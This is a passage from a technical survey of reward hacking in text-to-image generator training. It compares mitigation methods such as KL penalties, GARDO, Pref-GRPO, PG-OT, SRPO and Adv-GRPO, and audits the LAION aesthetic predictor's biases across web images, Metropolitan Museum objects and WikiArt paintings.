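The team also tried other rewards for 200 rounds each. PickScore alone gave a somewhat muted, recognizably AI-generated look. Alignment alone left obvious faults and no consistent style. Adding a separate question about whether the image was professional quality often made the pictures less photorealistic, while asking whether it looked photorealistic gave mostly realistic lighting.

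Asking the VLM about several qualities in one question worked much less well than asking about each separately and adding up the answers. The quality that was easiest to quantify seemed to dominate the VLM's answer, and training largely neglected the vaguer ones. For example, the answer to whether a picture shows a rowing boat and is beautifully composed may depend mostly on the boat. McAllister and colleagues report this as an impression from their tests and give no measurements.

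### Three possible causes of oversaturated colour

Oversaturated colour could come from high classifier-free guidance, from training data filtered by an aesthetic score, or from the reward. An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one and holds the others fixed.

Sadat and colleagues changed only the guidance formula in finished generators that had no reward training. They reduced the part of the guidance update that runs parallel to the predicted image. To measure saturation, they converted each picture to hue, saturation and brightness and averaged the saturation values, which run from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.28 to 0.18 for Stable Diffusion XL at a guidance setting of 15, and from 0.36 to 0.27 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a setting of 10. Song and Lai also reduced oversaturation in several versions of Stable Diffusion by changing only how guidance works.

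High guidance can cause the problem even when the training data wasn't aesthetically filtered. Sadat and colleagues got similar results with EDM2, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show. At a guidance setting of 4, EDM2's average saturation fell from 0.46 to 0.33.

The paired training of McAllister and colleagues shows that colours can become more and more saturated without guidance. Guidance was off throughout, and the training data of the starting generator did not change. However, the team judged the colour by eye and didn't measure it.

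Comparisons between rewards suggest that the choice of scorer is one cause of oversaturated pictures. Hong and colleagues got oversaturated pictures from Janus-Pro with HPS v2 but plain scenes with the detector. Clark and colleagues trained one generator on the LAION predictor, HPS v2 and PickScore in turn, keeping guidance at 7.5, and HPS v2 gave more colourful, less photorealistic results. Guidance and reward training can also add to each other's effects. When McAllister and colleagues combined them, the pictures took on a high-contrast look.

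None of these experiments tests the effect of filtering the training data, because each starts with a generator that is already trained. A proper test would train two generators from scratch, one on filtered images and one on unfiltered images, and sample both with the same guidance and no reward. Black and colleagues raised a related possibility when their generator's images became cartoonish as it learned prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", even though the reward was for matching the prompt, not for style. They suggested, but didn't test, that pictures of animals doing human activities are mostly cartoons in the original training data, or that simple cartoons were easier for the VLM to recognize.

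### Measuring the loss of variety

Variety can mean how much pictures for the same prompt differ from each other. McAllister and colleagues generated four pictures for each of 3,200 prompts and compared every pair using DreamSim, a network trained to reflect how similar images look to people. If e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of two pictures, scaled to length 1, then

difference = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² = 2 − 2·cos(angle between them)

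A pair of identical pictures gets 0, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 gets 0.2, and a pair with a cosine of 0.5 gets 1. The average over all pairs is the generator's diversity score. The team also used the diversity score from the OneIG-Bench benchmark, which gave closely matching results.

Variety fell under every reward, fastest with PickScore and slowest with the VLM's alignment score. The paired method lost variety in fewer rounds than Flow-GRPO but also raised the reward faster, and at equal reward the two had lost about the same amount of variety. The loss therefore seems to depend more on how far the reward has risen than on which of the two methods raised it.

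Losing some of the variety did little harm, because without guidance the original generator's pictures were very varied but poor. Reward training without guidance brought variety and prompt matching to about the levels that guidance gives, with more detail. A fair comparison should therefore start from the generator as people use it, usually with guidance on.

Variety can also mean how distinct a generator's images are when prompts ask for different things. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, DivGenBench, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Each of its 3,200 prompts asks explicitly for a particular attribute, with 800 prompts each for the identity of people, artistic style, layout and tone. Four metrics measure how much faces differ, how many styles appear, and how much layout and tone vary.

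Chen and colleagues give examples in which generators trained with existing methods produced similar faces, styles, layouts and tones for prompts that specified different ones. They call this preference mode collapse. The fault appears only across many requests, so a user might never notice it from one attractive picture.

### How researchers detect reward hacking

Human judgment is the final test of whether images have got worse, but collecting it throughout training is slow and expensive, so researchers usually train on one scorer and check the results with another. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and tracked the LAION score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to drop within 25,000 scored images, which they took as a sign of over-optimization.

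In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator only on CLIP's measure of how well an image fits its prompt, and tracked how three other scorers rated its images. ICT is a newer measure of prompt fit, and HP is a newer preference model.

| Change in score after | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
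| CLIP (the reward) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The measures of fit rose together while the preference scores fell, mostly after step 200. Clark and colleagues had also trained on CLIP and saw the pictures get worse after many steps, so the falling preference scores probably reflected a real decline in quality in this case.

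Averages can hide such conflicts when large gains on some images outweigh losses on others. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of images that improve on every scorer, which they call the joint domination rate, and the share that get worse on every scorer, the joint collapse rate. If training raises the PickScore of 90 out of 100 boat pictures and the LAION score of 70, but raises both scores for only 62, the joint domination rate is 62%. With Ba and colleagues' own training method, 48% of images improved on two scorers, but only 17% improved on all four.

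Disagreement between scorers doesn't always mean that a generator is exploiting one of them. A picture that follows its prompt more closely may fairly get a lower aesthetic score if the prompt describes something dull. Scorers can also all be wrong in the same way, which is harder to notice. In the test on 202 pairs, HPS v2 and DeQA were at chance and the LAION predictor did worse than chance, so a generator could produce more and more distorted hands without any of the three scores falling. Hong's evaluation has a similar weakness because ArtifactReward is a VLM and the judges of the final pictures were also AI models. The evaluation would miss any fault that all these models fail to detect.

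Changing the prompt is another way to expose a scorer's bias. Chen and colleagues describe an oily, over-rendered picture made for a prompt that asked for minimalism. HPS v2.1 gave it a high score, although a person scored it low. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the HPS v2.1 score for the same picture, which suggests the scorer had been favouring the glossy finish.

Human checks have mostly been informal. Black and colleagues looked through the pictures and picked the last version of each generator before its pictures began to deteriorate. Clark and colleagues published unselected samples, and McAllister and colleagues chose particularly bad examples to illustrate the stripes. In Hong's study, people labelled the 202 pairs but did not rate the pictures from the trained generators. In August 2026, *PAST* still described reward hacking as unresolved, and it supports its own remedy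 with example images.

Ba and colleagues ran a human evaluation in which their method won nearly 80% of comparisons, and Chen and colleagues also report that people preferred their results. These comparisons show which finished generator people like better, but not when a rising score stopped matching their judgment. Finding that point would require raters to compare pictures from several stages of training with the original generator's, without knowing which were which. The teams led by Black, Clark, Hong and McAllister did not run such a test.

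## Methods that limit reward hacking, and how well they work

Some methods limit reward hacking by restraining the generator, while others change the reward. A restrained generator may still learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, but more slowly or to a lesser extent.

### Stopping early and staying close to the original

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the images get worse. This adds no computation, but it gives up any later gains, and someone has to notice when to stop, which depends on the scorer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2 and saw image quality collapse at around step 160 while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

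Ba and colleagues looked for a metric they could use to detect reward hacking. They followed one prompt through 500 steps, and human experts judged that the damage began at step 200. The averages and spreads of four scores showed no clear break there, although CLIP's average fell by 45% between steps 100 and 500. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, did better, agreeing with experts about reward hacking on 90.5% of 200 samples at $0.015 per check.

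A KL penalty lets training continue but keeps the generator closer to its original version. Liu and colleagues tested it with GenEval and with a reward for correctly written text, neither of which has much to do with beauty. They used DeQA and ImageReward to measure how images for other prompts changed.

| Reward | KL penalty | Accuracy on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 63% (GenEval), 59% (text) | 4.07 | 0.87 |
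| GenEval | no | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text | no | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text | yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |

With PickScore as the reward, the DeQA score was about the same with and without the penalty, and the LAION score was higher without it (6.15 against 5.92). But in this case the unpenalized pictures converged on a single style, a loss of variety that scores for individual images did not reveal. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) extends the GenEval result to generators that work with discrete codes. Accuracy reached 93% after 3,300 steps with or without the penalty, and most other scores were much better with it.

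A KL penalty can add considerable training time. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared methods after equal numbers of training steps, and GenEval accuracy was 81% with a KL penalty and 94% without. A strong penalty can also keep a generator from learning new abilities. They trained a generator to draw up to nine objects and then asked it for ten, which the original model almost never got right. Accuracy was 28% without a penalty, 27% with a weak one and 9% with one four times as strong.

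*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger loss from the penalty. Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty but only to 21.84 with it, an eighth of the gain. Liu's team kept nearly all of the gain. The penalty's weight and the length of training probably explain the difference.

Even a well-tuned penalty doesn't correct the scorer. In theory, a generator trained to the optimum with a penalty of weight β draws each picture with probability

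p(picture) = p(original) · e^(score/β) / Z

where p(original) is the picture's probability before training and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original generator was equally likely to draw the grey lake that scores 7.2 and the orange one that scores 8.0. With β = 0.4, the trained generator draws the orange lake e² = 7.4 times as often. Doubling β lowers this to 2.7 times, but no value of β makes the grey lake the more likely of the two. The penalty remains a standard safeguard all the same, and *Flow-DPPO* (2026) still includes it in its description of how to train flow models.

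### Penalizing only the doubtful images

He and colleagues argue that most images don't need the penalty, since a scorer is often right about which of two pictures is better. Their method, GARDO, applies it only to the roughly 10% of images whose scores look least trustworthy. To find them, it checks whether two other scorers, the LAION predictor and ImageReward, agree:

doubt = share of the batch beaten on the reward − average share beaten on the other scorers

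If a picture beats 90% of its batch on the reward but only 30% on the LAION predictor and 20% on ImageReward, its doubt is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.

GARDO also replaces the original generator with a recent copy whenever the current version has moved too far from it, so that the penalty doesn't stop progress. Finally, it rewards variety. If an image scores above its group's average, GARDO multiplies the image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group. Below-average images aren't adjusted this way, so the generator isn't rewarded for making strange, bad pictures.

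The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval.

| Method | GenEval | LAION score | HPS v3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 63% | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 95% | 4.80 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, no penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 94% | 4.91 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on all images, no such division | 81% | 5.15 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
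| GARDO | 95% | 5.09 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as fast as unpenalized training and avoided most of the damage, though HPS v3 still fell slightly below its starting value. The LAION result is weaker evidence than it looks because He et al. list the LAION predictor and ImageReward as "unseen" measures, but used both to help decide which images to penalize. They did not use HPS v3 or PickScore for this.

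Replacing the reference copy also means that nothing permanently ties the generator to its starting point. In the test on written text, its HPS v3 score fell slightly, from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400.

The main tests of GARDO use rewards for counting objects and spelling words, and the LAION predictor and ImageReward can easily detect an ugly picture with perfect spelling. A reward for beauty would be a harder case. If all three scorers favoured warm light, their scores for the orange lake would agree and GARDO would not penalize it.

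### Win rates within a group

Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to the tiny score gaps that GRPO inflates when it divides by a group's standard deviation. In their method, Pref-GRPO, a VLM compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

win rate = comparisons won / (group size − 1)

GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages in the usual way.

The arithmetic doesn't quite support this explanation. If comparisons between the four images of hospital corridors that scored 5.80, 5.81, 5.82 and 5.83 follow the scores, the win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The advantages are then −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly as before, so the near-ties still count in full.

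Win rates limit the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven similar ones can get an advantage of up to 2.65 under ordinary GRPO. With win rates, it gets only 1.53 if it wins all its comparisons and the others rank in order. A picture that exploits a flaw to reach an extreme score therefore gains less from it. A separate judge may also decide near-ties roughly at random, so their effects cancel over many prompts.

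He and colleagues tested the tiny-gap explanation more directly by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. This recovered only a little of the lost quality. However, their reward was based on counting objects, which may produce fewer near-ties than HPS v2.

As a control, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the scorer and only converted its scores to win rates. This reduced the drift toward dark pictures in their examples and raised the result on UniGenBench, their test of how well images follow prompts, from 63.6 to 64.3. Replacing UnifiedReward with a VLM trained to compare images raised it to 69.5. About an eighth of the total gain thus came from the win rates and the rest from the change of scorer.

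Pref-GRPO also had the highest PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic score of the methods compared. These scores are poor evidence that it avoided reward hacking, because the FLUX version trained on HPS v2 also beat the original FLUX on all three, even though its pictures were visibly oversaturated. People checked only the AI judge behind UniGenBench, which matched the majority of five annotators 83% of the time. They did not rate how the trained generators' pictures looked.

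Comparing pairs of images takes longer than scoring single images. With eight images per prompt, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with sixteen it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### Targets that differ between prompts

Ba and colleagues blame another part of the training objective. Methods that pass gradients through several scorers often minimize

loss = C − (w₁·score₁ + w₂·score₂ + …)

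where the w's are weights and C is a constant that serves as the target for every prompt. But prompts differ in how high an acceptable picture can score. Suppose the best acceptable grey lake scores 7.5 and the best sunset scores 9. If C is 9, a perfect grey lake still has a loss of 1.5, and the generator can reduce it only by making an unacceptable picture, for instance by adding orange light.

The loss is flawed because it keeps falling after the picture is as good as it can be. The constant C doesn't cause this, since adding or subtracting a fixed number doesn't change the direction of training. Setting C to 7.5 would produce the same generator.

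For each prompt, PG-OT sets target scores that the generator can reach. Before training, the original generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and four scorers rate them. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier, and their scores become the targets.

During training, the program has to decide which new image should aim for which target. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. The cost here is the squared distance between scores. Suppose there are two scorers, the targets are (8, 6) and (6, 8), and two new images score (6, 4) and (4, 6). Sending the first image to the first target and the second to the second costs

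(2² + 2²) + (2² + 2²) = 16

The opposite matching gives a total of 4² + 4² = 32. The program therefore matches the first image to the target that is strong on the first score, and the second image to the one that is strong on the second. It then calculates how to change the generator's weights to shorten the distances between the images and their targets. In practice, it uses a slightly softened matching, in which an image can have several targets at once.

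These targets limit how far a score can rise, but they are still selected using the scorers. If one of the 50 lake images shows an orange lake and the scorers overrate it, that image also becomes a target.

PG-OT's other safeguard is to remove scorers altogether. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks the images for the damage each scorer typically causes. In the run that Ba and colleagues describe, it removed HPS at step 200 because of oversaturation and vertical stripes, and training resumed from step 100. At step 600 it removed CLIP. The two remaining scorers, ICT and HP, then guided a final stage in which the targets for each image were better ones made for the same prompt. Both scorers come from the team's earlier work, as does one of the two datasets used to classify them as strong.

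With PG-OT, 48% of images improved on both ICT and HP, but those scorers stayed in training, so the figure is weak evidence of quality independent of them. The next-best method, training on HP alone, reached 36%. The human study, in which ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, is better evidence. PG-OT won 76% of comparisons with the original generator, 74% with a version trained on HPS, and 61% with the version trained on HP alone. The lower win rate against the HP version suggests that the choice of scorer accounts for part of the benefit.

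The method is cheap to run. Preparing the targets took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each step took 3% longer.

### One image scored with two sets of words

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, try to cancel a scorer's bias instead of restraining the generator. They observed that training on HPS v2 produces reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. These biases seem to come mainly from how the scorer processes the image, regardless of the prompt.

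Their method, SRPO, scores each image twice, adding desirable words to the prompt the first time and undesirable words the second. The reward is the difference:

reward = score with "Realistic photo" − score with "CG Render"

Suppose the orange lake scores 8.0 with the first phrase and 7.6 with the second, while the grey lake scores 7.2 and 6.6. The orange lake has the higher ordinary reward, but the grey lake has the larger difference, 0.6 to 0.4, because the bonus for warm light raises both of the orange lake's scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Su and colleagues' CrossPairs use the same kind of cancellation to train a scorer.

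The subtraction also removes much of the scorer's general judgment of quality. The remaining reward mostly reflects how the scorer matches images to the chosen words, so the developer decides what counts as better by choosing them. Biases tied to those words remain. If the scorer associates warm light with realistic photographs, SRPO will still reward warm light.

SRPO passes gradients with a new method called Direct-Align, which adds known noise to a finished image, has the network remove a small part of it, and subtracts the rest exactly. This gives a clear image to score even from a very noisy starting point, so training can affect the early steps, where the composition forms. ReFL trains only late steps, which Shen and colleagues think makes reward hacking more likely.

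Every method trained FLUX.1-dev with HPS v2.1 as the scorer. Five annotators rated the pictures for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The last three columns give the share of top ratings.

| Method | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 22.67 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 16 |
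| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 23.03 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align raised the HPS v2.1 score, but people gave their images fewer top ratings than the original generator's. SRPO left the score unchanged, and its images got more than five times as many top overall ratings as the original generator's. SRPO's gain must come largely from the paired words, since Direct-Align with an ordinary reward did no better than the older methods. The PickScore results for that version and SRPO were nearly the same, although people saw a very large difference between them.

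The raters were told to look for realism, the same quality that SRPO used words to promote. The result therefore shows that the method can push a generator toward a chosen quality, and that these raters liked the change. A user who wants a different style, such as a flat cartoon, might need different words.

### A reward that learns from reference images

A fixed scorer has the same flaws throughout training, so a generator that finds one can keep exploiting it. Mao and colleagues train the scorer along with the generator. They noticed that existing scorers gave low scores to many high-quality images, and they use such images to correct the scorer.

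Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with a set of reference images. For each prompt, the team made eight with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than the Stable Diffusion 3 model they were training. Stable Diffusion 3 makes its own images and learns from their scores through GRPO. The scorer, meanwhile, learns to tell the two kinds of image apart by minimizing

loss = −log R(reference) − log[1 − R(generated)]

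where R is the scorer's output, between 0 and 1. If it gives an orange lake from the generator 0.8 and a grey reference lake 0.4, the loss is 2.53. Swapping the two scores lowers the loss to 0.73. Once the scorer has learned that the references contain less orange light, adding more of it no longer raises the reward, and the generator has to improve in some other way.

With PickScore as the scorer, Mao and colleagues retrain only the last two layers of its image encoder. They do this only when the generated images score higher on average than the reference images, which they treat as a sign of reward hacking. A program that checks spelling can't be retrained this way, so for text rendered in images they add a reward for similarity to the reference images.

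A second version does without preference data. It uses DINOv2, a network that learned about images without captions or ratings. The network itself stays fixed, and a small classifier on top of it learns to separate references from generated images. The classifier judges the whole picture and a random selection of small patches:

reward = 0.7 × score for the whole picture + 0.3 × average score for the patches

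The first part covers the overall scene, and the second covers texture and detail. The classifier gets ten updates for each update of the generator.

Twelve expert evaluators compared pairs of pictures, with three experts per pair. They judged that ordinary Flow-GRPO with PickScore had lowered image quality below the original generator's. Images from the generator trained with the retrained PickScore won 70% of quality comparisons with Flow-GRPO, and the final PickScores were almost equal (22.78 and 22.82). Against the original generator, they won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but still lost some image quality. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that part of PickScore's bias remains.

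Experts preferred the DINOv2 version to the original on aesthetics, quality and fit with the prompt, with a 72.4% win rate on aesthetics. It also won 93.5% of quality comparisons against PickScore-trained Flow-GRPO. Judged by PickScore alone, it barely improved, rising from 21.70 to 21.90.

To test whether the references could have improved the generator without any reward, Mao and colleagues fine-tuned the generator directly on them. The DINOv2 version beat this fine-tuned generator in over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality.

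The reference images now define what a good picture is. When the team used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime. References from Qwen-Image presumably pass on Qwen-Image's tendencies too, including any it learned from scorers.

Other researchers use image data to constrain training. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DDRL, which its developers tested with over a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations. The paper concludes that image data are critical for preventing reward hacking in large-scale training.

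### Restraint compared with repair

Only the last two methods directly change which qualities the scorer rewards in a picture, and in both, the developer chooses the new qualities.

| Method | What happens to the scorer's idea of a good picture | How people rated the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | unchanged, but the generator moves less far toward it | no ratings in Liu's tests |
| GARDO | unchanged, with a penalty where other scorers disagree | no ratings in the main tests |
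| Pref-GRPO | a different AI judge replaces it | no ratings of appearance |
| PG-OT | unchanged, until GPT-4o removes a scorer | won 76% against the original |
| SRPO | biases common to both sets of words cancel | top overall ratings rose from 5.3% to 29.4% |
| Adv-GRPO with DINOv2 | reference images replace it | won 72.4% on aesthetics against the original |

The human evaluations can't be used to rank the methods, because each team used its own generator, prompts and raters. A fair ranking would need the same people to judge images from every method, with each method using the same generator and scorer for training.

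## What the LAION predictor favours in photographs and museum art

Researchers can also look for a scorer's biases without training a generator, by checking which existing images it scores highly. Taylor and colleagues did this for the LAION predictor in the same study that traced its training data. They used three collections: the 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had scored at 4.5 or above, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York (the Met), and 81,444 works from WikiArt, a user-edited art encyclopedia.

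The audit mostly compares images above and below a score of 6.5, because researchers often treat images above that score as high quality. Only 0.026% of English-captioned web images reach it, compared with 0.07% of images from the Met and about 2.9% from WikiArt. The predictor therefore scores art well above ordinary web pictures, and most of the biases in the audit are differences between one kind of art and another.

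### Words in captions

For the web images, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that refer to groups of people. They measured how each word relates to passing 6.5 with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log(share of passing captions with the word / share of all captions with the word)

Suppose 2% of the captions in a collection contain the word "lake". If 4% of the passing captions (those whose images pass) contain it, the ratio is 2 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is 0.69. If only 1% do, the ratio is ½ and the PMI is −0.69. A PMI of 0 means that the word is as common in the passing captions as in the whole collection.

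PMI does not show how many images it is based on, so a PMI for a rare term means little without its count. If the word "punt" appears in 2,000 captions, chance would produce one passing image. Two passing images would give "punt" the same PMI as "lake" because of a single extra picture. In the real collection, about one image in 1,900 passes, so a term that appears in 10,000 captions should have about five passing images, and anything from three to seven would be unremarkable.

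Captions that mention women were more common among images scoring above 6.5 than in the whole collection, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also more common above 6.5, and mentions of Jews and Muslims less common. Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women to the "male gaze", the critic John Berger's idea that western art depicts women for a presumed male viewer. But images whose captions mention Asian or African people scored above 6.5 more often than those whose captions mention Europeans, which doesn't suggest a simple preference for the West. The team says this could also be because captions rarely mention that someone is white.

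Captions are weak evidence about what an image shows. LAION took them from alt text, which web pages attach to images for people who can't see them. Buschek and Thorp explain in *Models All The Way Down* that site owners often write alt text for search engines instead, as in "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". Online shops hosted by Shopify supply about 140 million of LAION-5B's images. The word "women" may therefore accompany a painted portrait or a handbag on a white background, and an LGBTQ+ term may accompany a poster with no people in it. The gap between men and women could come partly from how shops photograph clothes or how photographers title portraits. To isolate the effect of the person, a researcher would need pairs of pictures that differ only in the person shown.

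The caption result matters for training whatever its cause, because a generator learns from captions as well as pictures. A developer who trains on images scoring above 6.5 gives the generator relatively more examples of the word "woman" and fewer of "man".

The 25 largest source websites supply about 36% of the whole collection and 52% of the images scoring above 6.5. In the higher-scoring group, sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px, replace some of the shops and stock-photo agencies. Taylor and colleagues also count this as a harm, because the artists and photographers did not agree to supply training data for programs that may compete with them.

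### The Metropolitan Museum's collection

The Met's images allow a comparison across cultures and materials, because the museum records both. The table shows most of its departments.

| Department | Median score | Images | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 2,289 | 35 |
| Photographs | 5.41 | 6,685 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 5.06 | 60,889 | 13 |
| Costume Institute | 4.94 | 8,124 | 0 |
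| Asian Art | 4.93 | 30,597 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 12,292 | 49 |
| Arms and Armor | 4.82 | 7,260 | 0 |
| Musical Instruments | 4.75 | 2,498 | 0 |
| Modern and Contemporary Art | 4.73 | 865 | 1 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | about 37,700 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 6,191 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 4.70 | 6,887 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 4.65 | 13,269 | 0 |
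| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 13,054 | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 4.41 | 6,093 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.30 | 30,011 | 0 |

Only 177 images reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai (32 images) and Hiroshige (23), account for nearly a third. No African, Islamic or Egyptian work scored that high, and nothing from the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached even 6.

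Taylor and colleagues call this pattern an "imperial gaze", in which white, western taste sets the standard for all art. They attribute the result for the Japanese prints to the West's long fascination with "eastern" styles, but accept that the predictor's preference for flat, figurative work may also contribute.

It may be most of the explanation. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the western tradition, has the lowest median, and Medieval art also has no passing images. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts has one passing image among about 37,700. At that rate, a department of 6,191 images would be expected to have 0.16 passing images. We therefore can't infer from the zero for Africa, the Americas and Oceania how the predictor treats those cultures compared with Europe, and the two departments' medians are almost identical.

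The low-scoring departments mostly hold objects, which museums usually photograph alone against a plain background. Even a superb bowl or bronze makes a dull picture this way, whereas a photograph of a painting reproduces the painter's composition and colour. A low score for a carved mask therefore applies to the museum's photograph, and using it to judge the carving is a misuse of the predictor.

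Comparing only flat works would be fairer, and the Asian Art department allows a rough comparison of this kind. Sixty of its images passed, the same as the number of Japanese woodblock prints that passed, so apparently none of its Chinese, Korean or Indian paintings did. This could be a cultural bias unrelated to museum photography. But Hokusai and Hiroshige, both known for landscapes, made 55 of those prints, so the effects of subject and culture are hard to separate here.

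Statistical controls could help separate them. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026) used such controls in an audit of 1,500 Met records to test whether CLIP's aesthetic scores were lower for works by women. The analysis controlled for medium, period and image shape, and explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. Those scores measured how well images matched short text prompts, so the result doesn't carry over to the LAION predictor. Applying the same controls to the predictor's scores would show how much of the gap between departments remains.

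Applied to the Met's images, the first Stable Diffusion's cut-off of 5 would remove more than half of the Egyptian, Islamic and African ones and keep more than half of the European paintings. A generator trained on the result would be trained on fewer examples of Egyptian, Islamic and African art, whether the low scores came from an aesthetic preference or from grey backgrounds. The museum still scores well compared with the web, where the median image scores about 4.5. Only its two lowest-scoring departments fall below that.

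### Paintings on WikiArt

Most WikiArt images reproduce paintings and other flat works, so the problem of photographed objects largely does not arise. The collection covers mainly Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s and sorts their work by style and genre (subject).

| Genre or style | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 5.97 | 539 of 4,602 (11.7%) |
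| Portrait | 5.90 | 693 of 14,112 (4.9%) |
| Landscape | 5.87 | 505 of 13,358 (3.8%) |
| Illustration | 5.36 | 11 of 1,902 (0.6%) |
| Abstract painting | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 646 of 13,060 (4.9%) |
| Realism | 5.87 | 634 of 10,733 (5.9%) |
| Romanticism | 5.87 | 371 of 7,019 (5.3%) |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 12 of 2,235 (0.5%) |
| Pop art | 5.05 | 2 of 1,483 (0.1%) |
| Abstract expressionism | 4.96 | none |

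Works by the French painter Edouard Cortès, known for Paris street scenes, had a median score of 7.09, and 208 of the 214 scored above 6.5. So did 168 of 170 works by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes. Picasso's median was 5.51. Few art historians would rank Cortès above Picasso, so the score does not measure artistic importance.

These two painters also distort the genre results. If WikiArt files all their works under cityscapes, they account for 376 of the 539 cityscapes that passed. Without them, the pass rate for cityscapes would drop from 11.7% to 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. The apparent preference for cityscapes may be mostly a preference for one kind of Paris street scene, often painted at dusk with lit shop windows.

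Taylor and colleagues conclude that the score is more accurately described as a measure of photorealism. Their own figures don't quite support this. Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median than realist ones, the Met's photographs score below its European paintings, and woodblock prints make up a third of the museum images that passed. When Black and colleagues trained a generator to raise this score, the generator's pictures changed from naturalistic to drawn. These results fit better with a preference for recognizable scenes in almost any technique.

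The paintings are also evidence against the idea of a male gaze, at least in its simplest form. Berger's main example was the female nude, but only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nudes (0.16%) passed the 6.5 score threshold, compared with 2.9% of the whole collection.

The low scores for abstract painting are the audit's best-supported finding, because they rest on nearly 5,000 images of the same general kind as the paintings that passed. Whether they count as an error depends partly on how widely people share the preference. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ratings of 11,723 artworks by 553 people and found that people's tastes differed most over abstract and figurative art. Most people favoured figurative works, but 28% preferred abstract ones, and tastes varied continuously between the two extremes rather than splitting into separate camps. A score that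 predicts average liking gets the direction of preference wrong for that 28%.

Disagreement of this kind could explain why no abstract painting reached 6.5. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) cites earlier work by Vessel and Rubin in which people agreed less about the beauty of abstract images than of representational ones. Split votes average out near the middle of the scale, but they would not by themselves pull the median down to 4.94, when the average photograph in AVA gets about 5.5. The predictor must either have learned that people like abstract images less or have had too few of them to learn from. *Position* (2025) reports that HPS v3 also gives art low marks, scoring real paintings below the output of most modern generators.

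### Who rated the images, and who chose the ratings

To explain the biases, Taylor and colleagues used trace ethnography, reconstructing the predictor's development from documents its makers left behind. Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone. The researchers learned much of its history from an unlisted ten-minute video, which they found through an old message on LAION's Discord server.

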